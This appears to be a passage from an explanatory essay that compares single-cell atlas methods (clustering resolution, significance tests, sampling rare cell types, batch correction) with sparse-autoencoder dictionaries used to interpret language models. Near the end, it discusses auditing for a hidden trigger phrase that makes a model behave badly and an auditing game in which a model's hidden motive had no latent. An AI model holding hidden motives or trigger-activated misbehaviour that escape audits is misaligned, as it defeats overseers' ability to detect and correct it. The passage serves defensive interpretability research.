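Suppose each community has nine internal links, one link to the other community and one to the rest of the graph. Each community then has a total degree of 20, and e is 1. With γ = 1, the right-hand side is 200/m. It equals 2 in a graph of 100 links, so the communities stay apart, and 0.2 in a graph of 1,000 links, so they merge. The communities have the same links in both graphs, so the rest of the dataset determines whether the analyst sees one cell type or two.

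Fortunato and Barthélemy described this effect in *Resolution limit in community detection* (2006). It matters for atlases because their makers pool datasets. Adding a million liver cells to a lung study increases m but not the size of two small lung populations, which may then merge. Growing every population in proportion has no such effect, because both sides of the inequality grow by the same factor.

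Raising γ can separate the two small communities, but it can also break up a uniform group first. In the graph of 1,000 links, the two small communities separate once γ exceeds 5. Suppose the same graph also contains a uniform group of 40 cells with 10 links each, all inside the group, for a total of 200 links. Cutting this group into equal halves raises the score if fewer than 20γ links cross the cut, which is 100 links at γ = 5. A random cut crosses about 100 links and the best cut crosses fewer, so the algorithm would split the group before γ reached 5.

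*Limited resolution in complex network community detection with Potts model approach* (Kumpula, Saramäki and colleagues, 2006) showed that the resolution limit persists in a method with adjustable resolution. *Limits of modularity maximization in community detection* (Lancichinetti and Fortunato, 2011) showed that when communities differ widely in size, there may be no value of the resolution parameter γ that avoids both merging small communities and splitting large ones.

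### Cluster trees and resampling

Many analysts try several resolutions and keep the one whose clusters match their expectations. A cluster tree makes the comparison more systematic. The analyst clusters the cells at a series of resolutions and draws a line between two clusters at neighbouring resolutions if they share cells. If a cluster divides cleanly in two and stays divided as the resolution rises, the two parts are good candidates for separate names.

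*Selecting single cell clustering parameter values using subsampling-based robustness metrics* (Patterson-Cross, Levine and Menon, 2021) presents such a tree for about 11,000 human blood cells. At low resolution, some T cells of two different kinds shared a cluster. At moderate resolution, the clusters matched known types and subtypes. At high resolution, some small clusters contained cells from several major types, so merging clusters could not restore the types. This "shattering" can happen because the algorithm starts over at each resolution instead of subdividing its previous clusters.

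The software chooseR measures how stable clusters are. At each resolution, it draws 80% of the cells at random, clusters them, and repeats this 100 times. It then counts how often each pair of cells lands in the same cluster. A cluster scores well if its cells usually stay together and rarely join those of the nearest other cluster. chooseR recommends the resolution that gives the most clusters while keeping the typical score acceptably high.

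For the blood cells, chooseR recommended a resolution of 2 with one widely used program and 1.6 with another. These gave 29 and 30 clusters, respectively, and the two sets largely agreed. For neurons from the mouse spinal cord, it recommended 4. A resolution therefore has no fixed meaning across programs or tissues, and the resolution of 0.7 used in the lung-cancer study gives little idea of how fine its clusters were.

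The scores for individual clusters are at least as useful as the overall recommendation. In a smaller set of blood cells, the recommended resolution put two kinds of monocyte into one cluster and mixed T cells with natural killer cells, but the affected clusters had low scores. Patterson-Cross and colleagues acknowledge that chooseR's preference for many clusters may make it divide the cells slightly too finely.

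### Four levels in the mouse brain

A single resolution applies the same level of detail to the whole dataset, though some parts may need more than others. Lähnemann and colleagues therefore wanted maps that let a researcher zoom from whole tissues down to subtypes. Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues (2023) built such a map of the adult mouse brain in *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types*, sorting about 4 million cells into four nested levels.

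| Level | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| Class | 34 |
| Subclass | 338 |
| Supertype | 1,201 |
| Cluster | 5,322 |

Yao and colleagues worked from the bottom up. They clustered the cells, clustered again within the results, and compared every pair of clusters to find 8,460 genes that distinguish them. They then grouped the clusters into higher levels using only the genes for transcription factors, proteins that switch other genes on and off, because these genes best captured the relationships across the whole brain. Finally, they moved a small fraction of the clusters by hand.

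Neurons account for 5,205 of the clusters, and all other brain cells for the remaining 117. No single resolution would suit both the upper and lower parts of the brain, because the upper part has relatively few types of neuron, which differ sharply, while the lower part has many similar types.

Yao and colleagues also checked how reliably a cell could be assigned at each level. They hid a fifth of the cells at a time and used the rest to predict where the hidden ones belonged. The median accuracy was 98% for subclasses and 87% for clusters. Keeping several levels therefore lets a researcher who doubts a cell's cluster fall back on its subclass.

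### Testing clusters on the data that defined them

Accuracy figures like these are less reassuring than they look, because the classifier uses the same gene counts that defined the clusters. For example, suppose one gene's activity across 200 cells of a single type follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ. A clustering algorithm splits the cells at the average into 100 with low activity and 100 with high activity.

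The averages of the two halves differ by about 1.6σ. The standard deviation within each half is only about 0.6σ, so the standard error of the difference is 0.6σ × √(2/100), or roughly 0.085σ. The difference is nearly 19 standard errors, which would be overwhelming evidence for two cell types in an ordinary statistical test, even though there is only one. The test assumes that the groups were chosen without using the gene's values, but here they were chosen using those values.

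Statisticians call this double-dipping. *A knockoff calibration method to avoid over-clustering in single-cell RNA-sequencing* describes how it increases false discoveries when an algorithm divides cells too finely. The paper proposes adding artificial genes that statistically resemble the real ones but carry no information about cell type. If the real genes differ no more between two clusters than the artificial ones do, the data do not support the division.

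Testing the clusters on held-out cells does not solve the problem. In *Single cell RNA sequencing of human microglia uncovers a subset*, researchers trained a classifier on half of the brain immune cells, used it to predict the clusters of the other half, and merged clusters that it predicted with less than 75% accuracy. This removes vague boundaries, but the two false types in the example would pass easily, because the classifier would learn the cut-off from one half and apply it almost perfectly to the other.

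A better test compares each division with those the same procedure finds in data simulated from a single population. Grabski and colleagues published such a test, sc-SHC, in 2023. It works down a tree of possible divisions and accepts one only if it is cleaner than the divisions in the simulated data. In the example, the simulated cells would show the same gap of 1.6σ, so the test would not accept the division.

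*CHOIR improves significance-based detection of cell types and states from single-cell data* (Sant, Mucke and Corces, 2024) presents software that divides cells into a tree of clusters until the clusters are clearly too small, then compares neighbouring clusters from the bottom of the tree upwards. For each pair, it trains some classifiers to tell the two clusters apart and others on randomly shuffled labels. It merges the pair unless the real labels are significantly easier to predict than the shuffled ones.

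Shuffling the labels does not fully correct for using the same data to form clusters and to test them, because even an arbitrary split of one population at its average is easier to learn than random labels. The main evidence for CHOIR is therefore its performance in tests. In 25 simulated datasets with only one population, it was one of three methods out of 15 that consistently avoided dividing the cells. sc-SHC was another, but it sometimes merged distinct populations in more complex simulations. In a real mixture of 190 cancer cell lines, CHOIR was the only one of six methods to separate them all.

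The most convincing check used measurements that had played no part in the clustering. Sant and colleagues clustered 159,827 blood cells by RNA alone, then looked for differences between the clusters in 228 surface proteins measured in the same cells. Neighbouring CHOIR clusters always differed in several proteins. Some settings of other methods produced more clusters, but some neighbouring clusters then differed in none of the proteins. Sant and colleagues call this only "likely" over-division, because 228 proteins cover much less than the RNA does.

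Even a valid test does not determine which groups deserve a name. CHOIR split some of the cancer cell lines into dividing and non-dividing cells, which differ in state. More cells and deeper sequencing also make smaller differences detectable, so the number of significant clusters depends partly on how much sequencing a laboratory can afford. CHOIR can also take orders of magnitude longer than a single Louvain run on a large dataset.

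### From one base64 latent to many

Making an SAE's dictionary larger has an effect similar to raising the resolution. Bricken and colleagues illustrated this effect, called feature splitting, with base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. Their dictionary of 512 latents had one for base64, the dictionary of 4,096 had three, and the dictionary of 16,384 had many more.

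Of the three latents, one responded mainly to letters in base64 strings and another mainly to digits. The team could not explain the third until they decoded the strings that activated it most strongly and found readable text. The model was treating encoded text differently from other encoded data, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

The letter and digit latents also affected the model's predictions differently. Both made further base64 more likely, but the digit latent did much less to promote tokens made of digits. Bricken and colleagues think this is because the software that cuts text into tokens usually joins neighbouring digits into one token. This difference is an independent check on the split, much as the surface proteins were for clusters based on RNA.

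Latents in one dictionary could merge as well as split to form those of a larger one, so the dictionaries did not form a tree. Bricken and colleagues nevertheless conjectured that there was an ideal set of "true features", which an unlimited dictionary would find and smaller dictionaries would summarise. If so, choosing the right dictionary size would matter less than it seems.

### Moving latents between dictionaries

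Leask and colleagues tested this by moving latents from one dictionary to another, a method they call stitching. They used eight SAEs for the same layer of GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Google's Gemma 2 2B. If adding a latent from a larger dictionary to a smaller one reduces the reconstruction error, the latent carries information that the smaller dictionary lacked. If the error rises, the smaller dictionary already had much the same information, and the reconstruction includes it twice.

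Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they instead measured the cosine similarity between each new latent's direction and the closest direction in the smaller dictionary. In GPT-2, latents with a similarity below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, and more similar ones tended to raise it. For Gemma, the threshold was 0.4.

Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match among the 768 in the smallest. One of these responded to the phrase "make sure". Adding the unmatched latents to the smaller dictionary cut its error by almost 10%. The other latents mostly represented information the smaller dictionary already captured, but in a different way. They could replace groups of related latents in the smaller dictionary, which usually reduced the number of latents active at once.

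A larger dictionary adds new information and divides old information more finely. The error fell from 2.72 for the smallest dictionary to 1.14 for the largest. By contrast, raising the resolution of a clustering algorithm adds no information, since every cell already belongs to a cluster.

Some latents in the larger dictionaries resembled several latents in the smaller ones, which suggested that they were combinations of those latents. To break them into parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the latents' directions. It had to rebuild 49,152 directions, using an average of four of its 2,304 "meta-latents" for each.

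The latent for Albert Einstein broke down into meta-latents for science, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The latent for rugby included sport, Ireland and words beginning with R. To test such breakdowns, the team gave a language model the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

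The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When the team replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from that SAE, the reconstructions became only slightly worse. This supports the idea that large dictionaries contain many combinations of what small dictionaries list separately. But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the large SAE's directions, so the listed parts leave out much of what distinguishes "Einstein". The breakdown also doesn't show that the model itself assembles "Einstein" from those parts.

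Dictionaries of the same size agreed much better. In GPT-2, 94% of the latents in one had a close match in another, so size seems to have mattered more than the random start of training. That may not hold for other models, since Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts learned different features. Leask and colleagues also tested the dictionaries on eight classification tasks, such as judging the sentiment of product reviews, and found that the effect of size varied by task.

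### General latents with holes in them

A finer dictionary can have less reliable general entries. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In a dictionary of 300 latents, one latent responded to female words, including "she", "girl" and the names Lily and Sue. A similar latent in a dictionary of 1,000 didn't respond to "Lily", because that name had its own latent.

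Researchers call this absorption. When a general latent splits completely, anyone searching the catalogue can see that it is missing. After absorption, the general latent is still there, but it has exceptions that are probably missing from its label. A researcher who used the "female words" latent to find every mention of a girl would miss all the sentences that mention only Lily.

The training objective encourages this. Suppose the activation for "Lily" is f + l, where f is the direction for female words and l is specific to the name. An SAE with separate latents for f and l needs both to reconstruct the activation. If the Lily latent points along f + l instead, it can reconstruct the activation alone, just as accurately. Training rewards the SAE for using few latents, so it favours the version in which the latent for female words does not activate on "Lily".

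Bussmann and colleagues changed the objective. Their Matryoshka SAE, named after the Russian nesting dolls, contains several dictionaries, each of which forms the beginning of the next. Leaving aside a minor term, its loss is

Loss = Σ ‖x − x̂ₘ‖²

where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents alone, and the sum runs over m = 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536. Suppose the latent for female words is among the first 2,048 and the one for Lily is number 40,000. Four of the five reconstructions then have to manage without the Lily latent. If the general latent were silent on "Lily", all four would lack f and the loss would rise.

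To measure absorption, the team used a property whose correct value is known, the first letter of a word. They identified the latents that responded to each letter, then checked how often one of these failed to respond to a word because a more specific latent responded instead. The table compares the Matryoshka SAE with a standard one, both trained on Gemma 2 2B with an average of 40 active latents.

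| Measure | Standard SAE | Matryoshka SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |
| Training time | – | About 50% longer |

The Matryoshka SAE also did better in tests of whether removing the latents for one concept left other concepts intact. On most measures, its results improved or held steady as the dictionary grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 latents, while those of other designs often got worse. The gain is large and the loss of accuracy is small, but the absorption rate was measured on first letters, which are an unusual kind of concept, and it may be different for a concept such as deception.

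Matryoshka dictionaries are nested more loosely than the mouse brain atlas, where every cluster belongs to a particular subclass. A latent's position in the dictionary indicates roughly how general it is, but not which broader latent it falls under. Researchers still have to choose the sizes of the nested dictionaries.

### A test for atomic features

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) revived the idea of true features and derived predictions from it. They assume that a model builds each activation by adding at most K directions from a fixed list of M atomic features, and that the directions are distinct enough for the parts to be recovered from the sum. They prove that if the data contain enough combinations of features, a dictionary with fewer than M latents can rebuild every activation exactly only if it sometimes uses at least 2K latents at once.

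Real SAEs are probably too small to hold every atomic feature, and their reconstructions are only approximate. Peng and colleagues prove that, with the right number of active latents, a small dictionary should still find the most common features. A dictionary of size m is guaranteed to find feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m)

Here pᵢ is the share of texts in which the feature is present, T(m) is the sum of those shares for all features beyond the m most common, and C is a constant. As the dictionary grows, T(m) shrinks, and rarer features meet the condition.

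This leads to a practical test. An atomic feature common enough to appear in a small dictionary should also appear in every larger one, and in dictionaries trained on other texts where it is common. Broad features should eventually appear alongside narrower ones instead of being permanently replaced by them.

Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one list of numbers for search and comparison. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a close match in all five larger SAEs. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their latents. Principal components fitted to the same collections mostly had no matches, and the shared fraction never exceeded 15%.

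The most surprising prediction was that a broad feature would return after being lost to splitting. The table shows how often a latent for words beginning with "a" responded to three groups of those words.

| Dictionary size | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the dip with an example about pets. If the dictionary has room for only one latent on the subject, that latent will represent pets in general. If it has room for two, the most efficient pair is "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no latent responds to all pets. If it has room for three, it can have separate latents for pets, dogs and cats.

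But the SAEs also differed in how many latents could be active at once, from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the largest. When the team let the small dictionaries have as many active latents as the largest one, the dip disappeared. Splitting may therefore come mainly from allowing too few active latents, and only secondarily from dictionary size.

This may help reconcile the theory with the Einstein example. Leask and colleagues' eight GPT-2 dictionaries all averaged between 35 and 44 active latents, whatever their size. If Peng and colleagues are right, such a tight limit would encourage combined latents. Repeating the meta-SAE experiment on dictionaries with more active latents would test this explanation. If the explanation is correct, fewer latents should break down into interpretable parts.

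The results do not show that any particular feature is atomic. A combination that occurs often enough, such as a famous person's name, might also survive in every larger dictionary. About 30% of the latents did not survive. Peng and colleagues have not yet tested the layers inside a language model, where researchers have reported most of the splitting and absorption.

### What is still missing for dictionaries

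Several of the biologists' checks now have counterparts for AI models. Researchers can compare dictionaries of different sizes, much as biologists use a cluster tree, and can retrain a dictionary on different texts or from a different random start, much as biologists resample their data. Matryoshka SAEs provide nested levels, and Peng and colleagues recovered some of the missing family relationships by checking which latents are active together. In their largest dictionary for one model, they found 114,762 pairs of broader and narrower latents, which form chains such as food, potatoes and hash browns.

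These studies mostly report averages for whole dictionaries, whereas chooseR scores each cluster. A concept catalogue would be more useful if it scored each latent, giving the share of retrained dictionaries in which the latent recurs and the range of dictionary sizes at which it still appears. Users could then tell a dependable entry from one that appeared in a single training run.

The main gap is the lack of a significance test for splits. An SAE with spare latents may divide a uniform concept, just as Louvain clustering divides a uniform group of cells when γ is high. Bussmann et al. and Peng et al. both trained SAEs on simulated data with known features, but they did so to study the method, not to judge a particular split in a real model.

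A counterpart to sc-SHC could do that. Researchers would simulate activations with realistic noise in which base64 is a single feature that varies only in strength, then train a dictionary of 4,096 latents on them. If three base64 latents appeared anyway, the three in the real dictionary would need other evidence that they are distinct features. Comparing the texts that activate each latent would be double-dipping, because those responses define the latents.

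Effects on the model's predictions could provide that evidence, as they did for the letter and digit latents. But with enough text, almost any two latents will differ somewhat in their effects, just as almost any two groups of cells differ if the sample is large enough. Cataloguers would have to decide how large a difference justifies a separate entry, and the answer depends on how the catalogue will be used. A researcher studying how the model handles tokens needs separate entries for the letter and digit latents, but a single base64 entry is enough for someone who only wants to know whether a model is writing encoded data.

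## How much a catalogue leaves out

No resolution setting can reveal a cell type that nobody sampled, so whether an atlas is complete depends first on how its makers collected their cells. Statisticians can answer part of that question exactly.

### Ten cells of a rare type

Suppose that a cell type makes up 1 in 10,000 cells of a tissue, and a biologist wants at least 10 of them, enough for a small cluster. If the sample is a random draw of n cells, the number of rare cells in it, X, closely follows a Poisson distribution with mean λ = n/10,000. The chance of getting fewer than 10 is

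P(X < 10) = e^(−λ) × Σ λʲ/j!  (j from 0 to 9)

If a cell type makes up 1 in 10,000 cells, a biologist who wants at least 10 of them must sample about 157,000 cells to reduce the chance of falling short to 5%. A sample of 100,000 would contain 10 on average, but would fall short about 46% of the time. Common types require far fewer cells. *Experimental design for single-cell RNA sequencing* gives an example in which about 2,200 cells provide a 90% chance of catching 50 cells of a type that makes up 3% of the tissue.

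Davis, Gao and Navin (2019), in *SCOPIT*, extended the calculation to several types at once. For a 95% chance of catching at least 10 cells from each of ten types, each making up 1 in 10,000 cells, a biologist needs to sample about 200,000 cells. Adding types that are more common hardly changes this number.

An adult has about 20 trillion cells with a nucleus, so even the 10 billion planned for the full Human Cell Atlas would be one in 2,000. Regev and colleagues proposed sampling in stages, first sparsely and evenly, then more heavily where the early results justified it. They also wanted to purify some kinds of cell before sequencing. If purification makes a rare type 100 times more concentrated, 1,570 cells are enough instead of 157,000, but biologists can only purify a type they already know something about.

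The formula has the same limitation, since it starts from the frequency of a type that somebody has in mind. *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* applies it to an atlas of 4.2 million mapped cells. The paper assumes 19 rare types with 101 cells each and calculates how many cells it would take to catch at least 81 of each. This calculation shows whether a repeat of the study would probably find the same rare types. Davis and colleagues distinguish this from estimating how many types remain undiscovered.

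### Cells and people missing from the sample

Real samples are not random draws from the living tissue. Suppose a fragile cell type survives digestion only a quarter as often as other cells. Its share of the sample falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 40,000, and the biologist needs 628,000 cells. If none of the fragile cells survive, no sample is large enough. Quality filters can then also remove healthy but inactive cells.

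Sampling more cells from one person also doesn't show how cells vary between people. *Sensei*, a paper on planning single-cell studies, points out that calculators like SCOPIT estimate how many cells are needed from one biological sample, not how many samples are needed. The 2017 proposal for the Human Cell Atlas suggested sampling up to 100 people per organ, from three or four geographical sites, for the first draft. If 1% of people had a particular cell state, a random sample of 100 donors would have a 37% chance of missing it, however many cells each donor gave.

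Donors are not chosen at random either. Yang, Saravanan and colleagues found no ancestry label for 69.9% of the 10,125 Human Cell Atlas samples they examined in *Are different populations fairly represented in single-cell omic atlases?* (2026). The table compares the ancestry of the labelled samples with that of the world's population.

| Ancestry | Labelled samples | World population |
|---|---|---|
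| European | 56.5% | 9.4% |
| Asian | 21.1% | 59.4% |
| African | 10.4% | 17.6% |
| Latino | 6.2% | 13.6% |

Because of the missing labels, the European share could be anywhere from 17%, if none of the unlabelled samples came from Europeans, to 87%, if all of them did. Even the lower figure is well above 9.4%. Researchers can narrow the range by inferring ancestry from genetic variants in the sequencing data. A talk at GENEMAPPERS (2026), a genetics conference, described doing this for 15,185 samples from four atlas projects, including the Human Cell Atlas. About 77% had European-like ancestry, 8% African-like and 1% South Asian-like, while 0.01%, or one or two samples, had Oceanian-like ancestry.

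The gaps differ by organ. Yang and colleagues found that 83% of labelled skin samples and 79% of labelled lung samples were European, compared with only 39% of labelled gut samples. Immune samples made up 37% of the total, and musculoskeletal samples about 2%. The numbers of men and women were close overall, but 68% of the eye samples with a recorded sex came from men. Much of this reflects which hospitals and tissue banks supplied the material. The core of the lung atlas also includes no children.

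It is less clear how many cell types are missing because of these gaps. Ancestry affects gene activity within some types of immune cell, but Yang and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet proved that any cell type exists in only one population. Biohub's *Nature publishes collection of papers advancing the Human Cell Atlas* describes a breast atlas of 92 donors from varied backgrounds. Its makers found the usual cell types, two of which varied with ancestry. So far, narrow sampling seems more likely to misrepresent the normal range of a known type than to miss a type entirely.

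### Why rare concepts need large dictionaries

Interpretability researchers can generate as many activations as their compute allows, and they don't lose any to damage the way biologists lose fragile cells. But a concept with enough examples may still be missing from the catalogue, because a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has a fixed number of latents and training uses them to represent whatever reduces the total error most.

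Suppose a concept occurs on one token in a million, and giving it a latent would reduce the squared error by 1 each time. The average reduction is 0.000001 per token. Splitting the latent for a concept that occurs on one token in a thousand might reduce the error by only 0.01 each time, but that averages 0.00001 per token, ten times as much. The SAE will therefore tend to split the common concept first, and it can represent the rare one as well only if its dictionary is large enough.

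In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured this effect in Claude 3 Sonnet. They trained dictionaries of three sizes, but many latents were "dead", meaning they were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Dictionary size | Dead latents | Live latents |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | About 1 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | About 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | About 12 million |

They then took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals and foods. For each concept, they gave the model a short prompt naming it, then selected the five latents most active on the last token. A language model described these latents, and a person judged whether any description specifically identified the concept.

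The more often a concept occurred, the more likely it was to have a latent. A concept had an even chance of having one when its frequency was slightly below 1 divided by the number of live latents, or about once in 12 million tokens for the largest dictionary. By the same rule, a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would need a dictionary with around a billion live latents to have an even chance. The SAEs' training text resembled the model's own, so the experiment could not show whether a concept's frequency in the SAEs' text or in the model's mattered more.

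Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London and name tens of streets in many of them, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of the boroughs in their largest dictionary. They thought the full set of features was probably orders of magnitude larger than their catalogue. They expected that finding every feature in every layer with the methods of the time would take much more computing power than training Sonnet had.

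A concept without its own latent may still be represented by a combination of others. Templeton and colleagues point out that one latent for large cities that are not capitals and another for places in New York state would together identify New York City. Some of the "dead" latents may also have been active, but only rarely. If a latent is active on one token in 12 million, and those tokens are scattered at random, it has a 43% chance of never activating in a sample of 10 million.

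Researchers have since greatly reduced the number of dead latents. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), dead latents can make up 90% of a large dictionary if researchers do nothing about them, but they made up only 7% of the 16 million latents in Gao and colleagues' GPT-4 dictionary. That leaves about 15 million live latents, more than in the Sonnet dictionary, which is twice the size.

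An SAE with enough latents for every feature may still miss most of them. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, whose frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active latents. Three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Almost all the features each design recovered were among the most common. TopK recovered 99.9% when all the features were equally common, so its failure was due to the uneven frequencies.

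A common concept can be missing from the catalogue too. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if two features always occur together in the data, an SAE cannot reliably separate them without further assumptions. If every passage about a certain toxin in the training text also discussed its antidote, one latent could represent both.

### The error that remains

Researchers usually measure what an SAE misses by the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is 0 for a perfect SAE. It is 1 minus the fraction explained, the score that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used for NLAs. The three Sonnet dictionaries had FVUs of at most 0.35. Researchers also replace the model's activation with the SAE's reconstruction and measure how much worse the model predicts text.

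In the artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues, the sparse autoencoders that found 7% to 9% of the features left only about 29% of the variance unexplained (an FVU of 0.29). A low FVU is therefore poor evidence that a catalogue is complete, and it can also be misleading in real models.

Some activations contain a few enormous values that depend little on the text. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of the ten models they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. An SAE reconstructs that direction almost perfectly, which hides its errors elsewhere. If the direction has a share w of the variance, then

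FVU outside the direction ≈ FVU / (1 − w)

For the open model Qwen-2.5-7B, 1/(1 − w) is about 890, so SAEs that left only 0.037% of the total variance unexplained left 33% of the variance outside the dominant direction unexplained. Across the models tested, the unexplained share outside that direction ranged from 12% to 33% with 64 active latents. Removing the dominant direction before training cut the remaining error by a third in Qwen and by less than 5% in the other models. These were small dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens, so larger ones may do better. Published SAEs have the same problem, though less severely. In Gemma Scope 2, the error outside the dominant direction is about 2.1 times the reported error.

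### Patterns in the dark matter

In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) called the unexplained variance "dark matter" and asked whether it was just noise. They studied SAEs for two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For each SAE, they fitted a linear map (a fixed table of weights) to predict the SAE's error from the original activation, then tested it on activations they had not used for fitting.

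If an SAE had no latent for some direction, its error would be whatever the activation contained in that direction, and a linear map could predict it exactly from the activation. The maps predicted 15% to 72% of the variance in the errors, depending on the SAE. The size of the error was easier to predict, at 70% to 95%. Large SAEs also had high errors on mostly the same tokens as small ones.

The part of the error that the linear map could not predict is a bigger obstacle to completing a catalogue by enlarging it. As the dictionaries grew, this part stayed about the same size in the middle layers when the number of active latents was held fixed. Engels and colleagues also trained new SAEs on each part of the error. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variance unexplained, while the SAE for the predictable part left 54%, and the unpredictable part's latents were slightly harder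 to interpret. They concluded that the unpredictable part probably contains fewer concepts that new latents could capture. It still affects the model's predictions, because restoring either part improved them roughly in proportion to that part's size.

This limit may not be permanent. The unpredictable part shrank when the SAEs could use more latents at once, and in some other layers it also shrank a little as the dictionaries grew. Peng and colleagues traced the temporary loss of broad latents to the cap on how many latents can be active at once, so part of the dark matter may also come from setting that cap too low.

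### Searching for something that is not there

When a cell type is missing from an atlas, a biologist can still set a limit on how common it is. The chance that a random sample of n cells contains none of a type with frequency p is about e^(−np), which is 5% when p = 3/n. A type missing from the 584,444 cells in the core of the lung atlas is therefore probably rarer than about 1 in 195,000 cells in healthy adult lungs, provided that its cells survive preparation and the clustering would have separated them. The same arithmetic gives a much weaker limit for the 107 donors, since a type found in fewer than about 3% of people could easily be missing. A biologist can infer almost nothing from the absence about children or diseased lungs.

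An auditor looking for a dangerous concept in a model has less information to work from. Suppose the model behaves badly only after a trigger phrase that occurs once in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text. The phrase would appear about four times in the training data of an SAE trained on 40 billion tokens, and by the 2024 rule the SAE would need about 10 billion live latents to represent it. The concept's rarity in that text would not make it less dangerous. Ordinary text can also differ from what the model processes in use. The Sonnet dictionaries, for example, were trained on text that included no conversations in the chatbot's format.

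In the auditing game with Claude Haiku 3.5, the SAE had no latent for the model's hidden motive, so an auditor who took the missing latent as reassurance would have been wrong.

Much as biologists purify rare cells, auditors can train the SAE on text in which the suspected concept occurs once in a thousand tokens, so that even a small dictionary may have room for it. They can also train one linear probe to detect the concept in the original activations and another to detect it in the reconstructions. If only the first succeeds, the SAE has lost the information. If both succeed but no single latent matches, several latents probably represent the concept together. If both fail despite plenty of varied examples, that is evidence that the layer does not represent the concept in a form a linear probe can read, although another layer might. These checks only test for concepts the auditor already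 suspects, so they cannot show that a model is free of dangers nobody has thought of.

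## Separating technical differences from real ones

Two catalogues can disagree because researchers built them differently, even if neither is missing anything. A cluster may appear in only one laboratory's lung data because the donors differ, or because one laboratory waited longer before freezing its samples. Similarly, a latent may appear in only one model's dictionary because that model learned something extra, or because the two SAEs started training from different random numbers. Biologists have spent years trying to remove the technical differences without removing the real ones.

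### Where batch effects come from

A batch is a set of cells that a laboratory processed together. The enzymes used to separate the cells, the chemistry and the sequencing depth all vary between batches, and each can change the counts of many genes. A T cell may then resemble a B cell from its own batch more than it resembles a T cell from another batch, so a clustering algorithm will sort the cells partly by batch.

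Good experimental design prevents much of the confusion between technical and real differences. If two laboratories each process some healthy and some diseased samples, a difference between the laboratories that appears in both groups is probably technical. If one laboratory processes all the healthy samples and the other all the diseased ones, no algorithm can separate the effects of the disease from those of the laboratory without further assumptions. Lähnemann and colleagues mention another way to reduce batch effects, which is to add "spike-in" RNA of known content and concentration to the samples. Any unexpected difference in the spike-in counts must then be technical. But atlas makers mostly combine datasets from laboratories that never coordinated, so they have to correct the data afterwards.

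### Three ways to correct the data

Haghverdi and colleagues introduced the mutual nearest neighbours method in 2018. For each cell in one batch, the software lists the k most similar cells in the other batch, and vice versa. Two cells form a pair if each is on the other's list. The method assumes paired cells are the same type, so the difference between them estimates the batch effect. It then shifts every cell in the second batch by a weighted average of the differences for nearby pairs.

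The following invented example shows how this can go wrong. Each cell type sits at one point, k is 1, and the batch effect adds 3 to the second coordinate of every cell in batch 2.

| Cells | Batch | True position | Measured position |
|---|---|---|---|
| T cells | 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| B cells | 1 | (10, 0) | (10, 0) |
| B cells | 2 | (10, 0) | (10, 3) |
| Natural killer cells | 2 | (3, 0) | (3, 3) |

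The B cells pair correctly and give a difference of (0, 3), which equals the batch effect. But natural killer cells exist only in batch 2 and T cells only in batch 1, and each type is the other's nearest neighbour in the opposite batch, at a distance of 4.2. The software therefore pairs them, with a difference of (3, 3). If it shifts the natural killer cells by that amount, they land on the T cells, and the merged data contain one type where there should be two.

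If batch 2 had also contained T cells, at (0, 3), the T cells in batch 1 would have paired with them. The natural killer cells would have had no partner, and the software would have moved them by (0, 3) to their true position. Requiring pairs to be mutual therefore protects a type that exists in only one batch, as long as its nearest neighbours in the other batch have a better match. When batch 2 has no T cells, the mistake would happen even without a batch effect, because T cells and natural killer cells would still be each other's nearest neighbours and the method would remove a real difference between them.

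Harmony, which Korsunsky and colleagues published in 2019, works on principal components and alternates between two steps. It first sorts the cells into soft clusters, in which a cell can belong partly to several clusters, and it favours clusters that mix the batches. A cell's weight for a cluster depends on its distance from the centre, multiplied by roughly

(E/O)^θ

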